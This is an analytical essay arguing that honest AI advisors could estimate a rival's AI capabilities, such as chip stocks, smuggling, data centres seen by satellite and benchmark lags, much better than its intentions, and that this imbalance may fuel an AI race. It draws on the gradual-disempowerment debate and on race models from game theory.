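# Why rival capabilities are easier to measure than rival intentions

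## The argument and the terms it uses

A leader in a technology race wants to know a rival's capabilities and intentions. Capabilities cover the strength of the rival's programme, including how much computing power it has, how good its systems are, and how soon it could pull ahead. Intentions cover what the people in charge of the programme will do, above all whether they would cut corners on safety to finish first and whether they would keep an agreement to slow down. Leaders used to ask spies and analysts about both. In a race to build advanced AI, they can also ask an AI system, but they may get a good answer only about capabilities.

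*Capability* means what a rival could do with the computing power, models and people it has, whatever it plans to do. *Intention* means what the rival's decision-makers plan to do, including how much risk they would accept and whether they would keep their word. An *AI advisor* is an AI system that tries to serve one leader or organisation and reports truthfully to it. This definition excludes much of what people fear from AI, such as deception and sabotage. The argument is that even honest, competent advisors would mostly supply the kind of knowledge that makes rivals race harder.

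### The hope placed in AI advisors

The argument answers a hope raised in the debate over *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which claimed that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system turning on its owners. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because they need human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, that need disappears, and competition puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give more power to AI systems. The paper therefore calls methods for aligning individual AI systems (making each one follow its designers' intentions) "not sufficient". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this literature, places the paper in a new class of scenarios in which people lose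 influence slowly, unlike older accounts in which AI systems seize power suddenly.

An obvious objection is that people would ask their AI systems for advice, and a capable system on a leader's side would see the trap coming, warn the leader and look for a way out. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, credits Ryan Greenblatt with the objection that AI agents aligned to one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for that person or organisation, which he says the paper "didn't directly address". Duvenaud has also stated the objection more generally, as the claim that an AI system really aligned with someone would find a way to help them avoid "multipolar traps". These are situations in which several competitors each do what makes sense alone and all end up worse off.

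Applied to a race between two governments, the hope is that neither wants a disaster and each has an advisor that serves it faithfully. Each advisor would work out that mutual restraint is better than a mutual sprint, tell its leader so, and help draft terms that the other side could accept. This would require only well-advised self-interest, not altruism. Kulveit and colleagues include similar ideas among their remedies, such as AI delegates that advocate for people's interests and keep pace with the competition, better forecasting, and tools for cooperation and bargaining. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to their paper, goes further and suggests that work on the problem can wait, because a slow danger becomes easier to understand as it unfolds and powerful AI could help with the response if it was not severely misaligned.

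In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called good advice from aligned AI systems the biggest reason for hope. He doubted that it would be enough, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it. His example was the approach of a world war, when even efforts to prevent the war can contribute to it.

In his written replies, Duvenaud considered an arms race among several small states, each with its own "AGI diplomat" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The diplomats might stop the race. They might also end up in a contest of precommitment, each hurrying to bind its side to a position before the others can. Or the less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually disempower their side. Duvenaud said he was not certain which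 to expect. He sees the crux as an empirical question, whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If the "tax" for coordinating is low, he said, things may go well, but if it is high, competitors might knowingly walk into the trap.

"Smarter" can mean several things, though. An advisor adds knowledge about the rival, among other things, and knowing what the rival can do may have quite different effects from knowing what it wants.

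### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Advisors can estimate a rival's capabilities far better than its intentions.
2. An honest advisor mostly reports what it can establish.
3. Knowledge of a rival's capabilities makes racers more reckless. They accept more danger for a better chance of finishing first.
4. Knowledge of a rival's intentions reassures, at least where the rival would be willing to hold back.

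If all four hold, fuller information would mostly feed the race.

Premises 1 and 2 concern which truths reach a leader, and premises 3 and 4 concern how those truths affect the leader. Suppose an advisor reports that the rival has about as much computing power as the leader's own programme, give or take a fifth, and that its best model trails by a few months, but that the advisor cannot tell whether the rival's leadership would honour a deal. Even if the report is true and carefully worded, the leader has learned that the race is close and nothing new about whether the rival would agree to stop racing. The rival reads a similar report about the leader. Both may privately prefer to slow down, but neither report contains the information about the other side's intentions that would let them do so.

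Premise 3 comes from a mathematical model of AI development. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) found, to their surprise, that the danger in their model increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The *AI race* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, classes this as an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Premise 4 draws on another game theory model, the assurance game, in which each side would cooperate if it could count on the other to do the same.

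Premise 2 allows an honest advisor to give a probability for a rival's intentions, as long as it presents the probability as a guess. How much weight a leader would give that guess is a separate question. Premise 4 is qualified because learning that a rival intends to race whatever happens would reassure nobody. The conclusion is about a balance, so someone who accepts it can also accept that some facts about capability calm a race and that some intentions become known.

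Duvenaud's doubts are easy to confuse with this argument, since both predict that good advice may fail to stop a race. Duvenaud worries that parties who all see the danger may still find that an agreement requires them to give up too much. The four premises place the problem earlier, in what the parties can learn about each other. Either concern could be right without the other. Better bargaining tools might help with the first problem, but solving the second requires making intentions easier to read.

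People who accept premise 3 may conclude that rivals should hide their capabilities. The EA Forum entry, which follows a footnote by Armstrong and colleagues, warns that if teams widely believe ignorance is safer, they may adopt a culture of secrecy, which may impede trust between them. On the argument's own terms, this would do more harm than good. Secrecy would hold back some of the knowledge that premise 3 treats as dangerous, but it could also cut off the contact through which rivals might learn things that reassure them.

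### Threat as capability times intent

The distinction between capability and intention is much older than the worry about AI. In *The origin of threat assessment*, Helen Greenhough looks for the source of an adage she had met as an analyst in the defence sector, that threat equals capability times intent. It appears to come from a 1958 article on Cold War disarmament by the American political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". People in defence still use the adage.

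The formula has no natural units, but scoring each factor from 0 to 1 shows how it behaves. A rival with a very strong programme and almost no wish to use it against anyone might score 0.9 for capability and 0.02 for intent, giving a product of 0.018. An implacable but nearly powerless rival, at 0.02 for capability and 0.9 for intent, has the same product. A rival at 0.5 on both scores 0.25, about fourteen times as much. If Singer had added the two factors, the first two rivals would have scored 0.92 each and the third 1.0. Because he multiplied them, a value close to zero for either factor removes most of the threat, however large the other one is.

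Singer focused on capability, and discussed a plan to lower it by transferring weapons to United Nations custody. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat instead fell to zero because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Suppose an advisor is very confident that a rival's capability is 0.9, but can say only that its intent is between 0.05 and 0.9. By the same arithmetic, the threat is anywhere from 0.045 to 0.81, an eighteenfold range. A sharper estimate of capability, such as 0.88, would barely narrow that range. The leader has to supply the estimate of intent, and a cautious leader will probably choose a high one.

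Singer's equation describes the threat that an observer perceives, which can differ from the real one because both factors are estimates. Applying the equation to AI instead of Cold War arsenals also requires a broader meaning of "intent," which in a military setting suggests a wish to do harm. In an AI race, a rival with no ill will can still be dangerous if it is willing to risk using a poorly tested system, since an accident could spread beyond its borders. Intention, as defined above, therefore includes the risk that a rival's leaders would accept.

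### Race models, safety and enmity

A *race model* is a mathematical game in which rivals trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. Economists built earlier versions of these games to study firms racing for patents. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work to model a race between AI companies, and cites Armstrong and colleagues on how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

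In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some ceiling μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, explains capability as the speed at which a firm could develop the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Each team then picks a *safety level* *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its technology works without a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's *s*.

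So every team gives up speed when it adds safety. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, and both choose a safety level of 0.6. A scores 0.1 and B scores −0.1, so A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. If B had cut its safety level to 0.3, it would have won with a score of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would have been 70%. The ceiling μ on capability determines how tempting such a cut is. A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, one point will rarely overturn a lead, but if they range from 0 to 1, it can overturn any lead.

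*Enmity*, written *e*, measures how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. The model scores a team's own safe victory as 1, a disaster as 0, and a rival's safe victory as 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity can affect whether a team cuts corners. Suppose a team could win only by dropping its safety level to 0.5, while its rival would otherwise win at a safety level of 0.9. Winning is worth 0.5 to the team on average. Letting the rival win is worth 0.9 × (1 − *e*), which is 0.81 at an enmity of 0.1 and 0.18 at an enmity of 0.8. The team therefore does better to let the rival win at the lower enmity, but to cut corners at the higher one.

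The model has three information conditions, which differ only in what teams know about capabilities: teams know nobody's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. Enmity is the same for all teams, so teams are never uncertain about a rival's enmity. A team's choice of safety level is an intention, but its rivals do not have to detect it separately. They can infer it from what they know of capabilities and payoffs, assuming everyone plays the best available strategy. The model can therefore bear on premise 3, but premise 4 needs a game in which players are unsure what kind of rival they face.

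A *benign rival* would hold back if it expected the other side to hold back, while a *hostile rival* would race regardless. Their current behavior may not reveal which is which, because a benign rival that expects its opponent to race will race too. It will buy the same chips and release models on the same hurried schedule as a hostile one.

Hostility also differs from enmity. A benign rival may have high enmity because it dreads defeat, yet still prefer a mutual pause to a dangerous race. A hostile rival may bear the other side no grudge but think that winning is worth the risk.

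## How a rival's AI capabilities are estimated

Whether a rival is benign or hostile, its AI programme needs chips, buildings to house them and customers to pay for them. Analysts use the traces these leave to estimate how much computing power the rival has, how well its models perform and how widely people use them. The most disputed estimates concern China. American export controls have led Chinese companies to smuggle some chips and use others in foreign data centres, so nobody outside the country knows exactly how many they have.

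### Chips bought and chips made

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count would mislead, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵. The Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, is about 0.77 H100e, so a million of them count as 770,000 H100e.

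*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, splits China's supply of computing power into four channels: foreign chips bought legally, chips made in China, smuggled chips, and chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet.

Legal purchases are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD, the American companies that sold nearly all of the chips, are publicly listed and report their revenue. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, combines these reports with analysts' coverage and press accounts, as its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. In outline, an analyst divides the revenue from a chip by its price to get the number sold, then multiplies by the chip's H100e value. For example, China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the US government restricted sales in April 2025. ChinaTalk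 counts about 1.5 million chips, which implies a price near $12,000 each. At 0.15 H100e per chip, they total about 224,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk estimates that all legal purchases total about 460,000 H100e, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 395,000 and 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, an old chip. Nvidia sold it worldwide, including to China until export controls barred those sales in October 2022, so analysts have to guess how many went to Chinese buyers. The H20 doesn't have this problem because Nvidia designed it only for China.

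ChinaTalk estimates chips made in China at about 904,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of these. The counts come largely from company reports, and several Chinese chip firms plan to list their shares, which would require them to publish more.

Estimates of Huawei's chip output have changed a good deal. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) cited a report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips of all types that year, most of them 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025. Foreign parts may explain some of the difference. Blablová and Rahman mention an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC shipped more than 2 million pieces of Ascend silicon to Huawei's shell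 companies despite export controls. A count based only on what Chinese factories could make would have missed these parts.

The figures for 2025 agree much better. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported shipments of about 812,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

For 2026, Epoch AI started from memory, because a shortage of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor limits how many chips Huawei can finish. It went through each source of memory and asked how many chips that source could support:

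- memory of a slower type, for about 750,000 chips
- a stockpile of Samsung memory and units smuggled in 2025, for about 430,000
- fast memory made in China, for about 240,000
- other smuggled memory, for about 80,000

The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. The *Wall Street Journal* had separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output for the same year at 23 million H100e, which makes Huawei's share less than 4%, or at most 6% at the extremes of its ranges.

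### Customs records

Countries record the goods that cross their borders, so trade statistics are another way to track chips. Epoch AI's research page *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Customs categories are crude. Taiwan's public export figures, for example, put cheap laptops and very expensive AI servers under a single heading, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. A jump in imports or exports can still be worth investigating. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than the $4.88 billion it imported in all of 2024. Malaysia may have been building data centres, or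 traders may have been sending the chips on to China, and import totals alone cannot show which.

Comparing trade records from both ends of a route can help analysts estimate chip smuggling. The exporting and importing countries each record the same shipment, so their totals should roughly match. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

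### Smuggled chips

Smugglers try not to leave records, so analysts must infer the total smuggled from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does this in two ways.

To estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China, Epoch AI first added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to the equivalent of about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

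Most of the uncertainty comes from that scaling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the diverted computing power, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the discounted cases amount to 130,000 H100e, the true total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.3 million at 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that the rate cannot be determined from the evidence.

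The other calculation starts with sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers have to be visible enough to find customers. Reporters counted between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range of possible seller numbers by a range of yearly sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

The diversion-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million) through the end of 2025, and the resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch AI combined them into its headline estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

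The blended range is narrower than either of the ranges it combines, and it may be a little too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces the error if their mistakes are unrelated. Here, both estimates use some of the same press reports and probably include some of the same chips, as Epoch AI notes, so a mistake in one may recur in the other.

Agreement with other researchers is also weaker support than it looks. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended their work to estimate 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 (194,000 to 1.3 million), and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on Grunewald and Fist's. All three figures therefore depend on similar assumptions about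 how much a typical vendor sells.

The estimates are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e smuggled in 2025 before the Supermicro indictment became public, and 312,000 afterwards, a 30% increase.

### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre in Malaysia or the United States and use them from China, which American rules generally permit. ChinaTalk's median estimate for this channel, which it calls "the mother of all uncertainties", is about 1,026,000 H100e, more than for any other channel.

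Aqib Zakaria listed the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use or build abroad and gave each a range of possible sizes. The largest is one that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. He then added a multiplier for undiscovered access, and the simulation returned a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The four big American cloud providers know their own customers and could narrow that range immediately, but none would tell him what share of their capacity served Chinese firms.

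Rented chips may also be worth less to a rival than chips at home. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, and a foreign government could cut off access to them, which it could not do with chips already in China.

### Adding the channels up

ChinaTalk's four channels add up as follows, in H100e:

| Channel | Central estimate | 90% range | Main source of doubt |
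|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China's share of early A100 sales |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | conversion of Chinese chips to H100e |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | undetected smuggling |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | undisclosed cloud customers |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The low and high ends of the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. That would be right if all four estimates erred in the same direction, but if their errors are independent, some should cancel out. Combining them with a common rule of thumb for independent errors, the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

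Epoch AI's total is smaller than ChinaTalk's, mainly because it leaves out rented chips. Epoch AI's smuggling report puts alleged smuggling at nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million legal and domestic chips. With the smuggled chips added, the total runs from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million, with a median a little under 1.9 million. ChinaTalk's figure without rented chips is about 1.8 million. The top of Epoch AI's range and the centre of ChinaTalk's are both 2.8 million, but this is a coincidence, because only ChinaTalk's figure includes rented chips.

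Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power also vary widely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5% for the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. The customs estimate gives about 10%. ChinaTalk's total is 14% of a world total of 20 million H100e. Each percentage may be accurate, but an advisor that reported one without explaining what it included would mislead its leader.

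Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked backwards from the computing power that China's models would need for training and for serving users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two writers compared results only after finishing. Even so, ChinaTalk claims confidence only that the number is correct "within an order of magnitude".

The other check is a Chinese government speech, cited by a reader who commented on the article, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That would be about 800,000 H100e if the speech meant 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if it meant 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast.

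An exact count in H100e would still leave some doubt about what the chips can do. The Ascend 910C is rated at 76% of the H100's power, but Blablová and Rahman report that it reached only about 60% when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested it. At 60%, the 650,000 such chips in ChinaTalk's count would be equal to 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. Conversely, H100e can understate what the H20 can do, because that chip has little arithmetic power but plenty of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

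### Data centres seen from above

Large numbers of chips have to be housed somewhere, and they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Analysts can estimate both from satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres describes the steps.

Researchers look for a building with rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation nearby, a combination that distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and the fans on each and measure the fans. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, they know roughly how much heat a unit of that size can remove. Two formulas then lead from the photograph to the chips:

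IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

IT power is the electricity the computers themselves use. Epoch AI sets the overhead in the lower formula at about 1.74 for many servers, so 200 megawatts would run about 115,000 chips that draw one kilowatt each. SemiAnalysis did a similar calculation for Colossus 2, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. It counted 119 cooling units there in August 2025, took them to represent about 200 megawatts, and concluded that this could power roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

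The method has been accurate where its estimates could be checked. Epoch AI estimated the cooling capacity of one building at a Google site in Omaha at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the method can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

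Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method in China, a less open country, by tracking Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, building by building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 one building was running, which Epoch AI inferred partly from the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not yet count it because a crane still stood over it and no water vapour rose from the towers. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, now the world's largest AI data centre.

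Epoch AI had two other clues for the power estimate. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that the cooling equipment on all four buildings designed for AI implies 286 megawatts, while the substation could supply 304 and the backup generators 230, about a fifth less than the cooling estimate.

Estimating computing power from electrical power is less certain because satellite images can't show which chips are inside the buildings. Epoch AI inferred the mix, about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, from what Huawei was selling at the time. According to figures that Xataka attributes to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same electricity. If the buildings secretly held those instead, the campus would have about 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that only 76% of the racks are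 in use, based on a reported rate for the area. If all the racks were full of Huawei chips, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e.

It is harder to confirm that a data center contains chips in China than in the United States. Tom's Hardware, reporting on a 1-gigawatt site that the Chinese developer Z.ai had switched on, noted that China can build such a shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that another campus, in Inner Mongolia, had its first 120 megawatts ready in under a year. For sites like these, power capacity gives only an upper limit on computing power.

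Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power (range 30% to 79%). The database concentrates on the United States and can miss small sites and buildings without visible cooling. When the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, it treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned expansion.

An analyst in Beijing studying American companies would have an easier time, because data centre developers file public permits that list their generators, and publicly traded companies have to report their spending. Epoch AI has six sources on the power capacity of the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, and they give values between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images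 as an independent check on permits and company statements, and suggests that the images could one day help to monitor agreements on AI.

### How well the models perform

A rival's released models are much easier to examine than its data centres, because anyone can use them. Many Chinese companies publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) outsiders can download and run on their own machines. A tester can then repeat every measurement, adjust the model to stop it refusing dangerous tasks, and see how much it improves with better tools. Other models are available only through an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers. Testers can still question these models, but the developer can block the testers, change the model without notice or see what they are testing.

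Testers give each model the same set of problems, called a *benchmark*, and compare the scores. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this. In 2025 it evaluated several DeepSeek models and found them behind the best American ones. A government tester can also write its own problems and keep them private, so that developers can't train on the answers.

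Scores mean little to a leader, so analysts often convert them into a lag, the time between a leading model first reaching a given score and a chasing model reaching it. If one side's best model scored 60% in January and the other side's best did so in May, the lag is four months. Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated four to seven months in July 2026, but it measured only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The lag in those tasks may differ from the lag in mathematics or general usefulness.

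Chance alone makes a lag estimated from a single benchmark rather imprecise. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points, so its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If the leading models gain 30 points a year on that benchmark, a 10-point error shifts the estimated lag by four months. If the measured lag is four months, the true lag could then be anywhere from zero to eight months. Larger and more varied sets of problems reduce this error.

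Other errors tend to make a model look less capable than it is. If testers use the model clumsily, give it too little time or supply poor tools, its score will be too low. A rival that knows the model better may get more out of it. An honest report would therefore present a test result as the minimum the model can do and describe how hard the testers tried.

### How widely people use them

Deployment shows whether a rival's technology is spreading through its economy and whether it earns enough to buy more chips. The usual measures are revenue, numbers of users and surveys of businesses.

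Revenue is the easiest of these to check. A listed company must publish audited accounts, and investors can sue it if the figures are false. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese firms' revenue took more work to count because it comes from five streams, including licensing fees and the extra cloud and advertising business that AI brings in. For indirect earnings like these, analysts have to decide how much to credit to AI.

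Figures for individual companies vary in quality. People familiar with Z.ai told Bloomberg that the company was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Such figures usually multiply the latest month's subscription revenue by twelve, so they could fall the next month. But Z.ai has sold shares in Hong Kong, so its published accounts should eventually show whether the claim was right.

Revenue can also be a poor measure of use. If Chinese firms charged a fifth of American prices for the same work, 10% as much revenue as American firms would mean half as much use. A firm that publishes an open-weight model earns nothing from people who download it and run it themselves, however many there are.

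User counts are an imperfect measure of AI use because companies usually supply them and choose the definition. Someone who opens an app once a month and someone who works with it all day can both count as one user. Outside firms can track downloads and website visits, but they miss AI features inside office software. Business surveys can capture that use, but the results depend on the wording, since a firm where one employee has tried a chatbot could truthfully say that it uses AI. If American businesses are asked about use in the past two weeks and Chinese businesses about any use so far, the Chinese figure will be higher even if businesses in both countries behave identically.

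Hardware limits all of these claims, because every answer a model produces takes chip time. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* uses this reasoning to assess what DeepSeek could realistically do with the computing power it reportedly has. Companies sometimes reveal that they have reached the limit. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscribers after launching its Kimi K3 model, saying it wanted to save its computing power for existing ones.

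### What the measurements miss

The lag between companies' released models is not a direct measure of the lag between their unreleased ones. Suppose the leader releases each model two months after finishing it and the chaser releases at once. A four-month lag between releases would then mean a six-month lag between finished models. If instead the leader released at once and the chaser waited four months, the same four-month lag between releases would mean the two were level.

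A country's total computing power puts only a loose limit on estimates of its AI capabilities. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the 400,000 Ascend chips Huawei reportedly aimed to make in 2025 could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations in a year. But dozens of developers compete for China's chips and use many of them to run existing models. Analysts also cannot tell from a national total whether someone has gathered enough chips in one place for a single large, secret training run.

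Better methods are even less visible. If a laboratory finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the computation, it has in effect tripled its chips, with no change visible in satellite images or customs records. Outsiders learn of it when the laboratory publishes the method or releases a model that seems too good for the chips it is thought to have. Such a model could also mean that the laboratory had more chips than outsiders thought. Outsiders were similarly unsure what hardware was behind DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026. The company said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips. To judge whether DeepSeek had also trained it on them, Tech Buzz China had to draw on technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates.

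Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing top models once those models solve nearly every problem. A rival model that does the same will appear to have caught up, even if the leading model could solve much harder problems. Faulty problems can also hide differences between top models. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the problems, a perfect model will score 90% and a slightly weaker one may score about the same. Problems that have leaked into a model's training data inflate its score.

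The ability to complete long tasks is harder still to measure. Some test suites grade models by the longest tasks they can finish, based on how long a skilled person would need. If the longest task in the suite takes a person two days, a model that finishes almost everything can only be recorded as capable of "at least two days". Two rivals' models could both receive that grade even if one could do a month's work unaided. To extend the suite, its designers would have to write month-long tasks and pay skilled people to complete them, and stronger models might appear before they had finished.

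These gaps are widest for the strongest models, which would decide a close race. An advisor can be fairly precise about what a rival had released by last spring, but much less precise about what it will have next spring.

### How wide the errors are

Dividing the top of each range by the bottom gives a ratio for comparing the errors. For ChinaTalk's estimates, the ratio is about 1.4 for legal purchases, about 2 for chips made in China, 3 for rented chips, about 7 for smuggled chips and 2.7 for the total. For Epoch AI's, it is 5.5 for smuggled chips but about 1.9 for all the chips inside China, because the other channels are known better. The UK AI Security Institute's range for the lag on cyber tasks is three months wide. The comparison of Chinese and American AI revenue is a single rounded figure, so a careful advisor would have to add a range.

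Estimates also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling every nine months. If a rival's stock grew at that pace, an estimate would be too low by a factor of about 1.6 after six months and 2.5 after a year. By then, the error from its age would be larger than most of the errors in the original count.

Even a wide range can answer some questions. Epoch AI estimates Google's computing power alone at about 5 million H100e, slightly more than the top of ChinaTalk's range for all of China. So an advisor could tell an American leader with some confidence that China had less computing power at the end of 2025 than the largest American companies combined, without knowing whether China had 2 million or 4 million H100e.

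Events can also show a numerical range to be wrong. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to be running by late December 2026, which would raise the campus to about 104,000 H100e, and satellite photographs will show whether the building's fans are turning. Analysts will be able to check Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 against shipment reports, as they did with the figure of 200,000 for 2024. If an advisor gives many 90% ranges and the truth falls outside half of them, its leader can tell that it is overconfident and widen the next range. Some quantities, probably including the number of smuggled chips, may never be known for certain. Even then, each new indictment or trade figure gives analysts a reason to revise the estimate, and anyone can see how much it changed.

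## Why intentions are harder to read

An analyst who misjudges Huawei's chip output will probably find out from the next shipment report, but one who misjudges whether China's government would keep an agreement to slow down may not find out until both sides have signed one, when the mistake could do great harm. Intentions are hard to read for several separate reasons, and an inspection that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

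### What makes a plan hard to observe

A chip leaves traces with the companies that make, ship and power it, but a plan may exist only in a few people's heads. Suppose the head of an AI company has privately decided to release a model even if its last safety test goes badly. No customs record or satellite photograph would show this, and her own staff may not know. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato points out in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, that even in the United States, an open society, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against major rivals. They want to keep the plans secret, and they can lie if pressed.

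Leaders may also gain by misstating their plans. A government that intends to build powerful AI as fast as it can has a reason to talk about caution, because its rival may slow down if it believes the talk. A government that would gladly accept a pause may talk about winning at all costs, either to deter its rival or to get better terms. Neither statement is strong evidence, since a government with the opposite plan could have made it.

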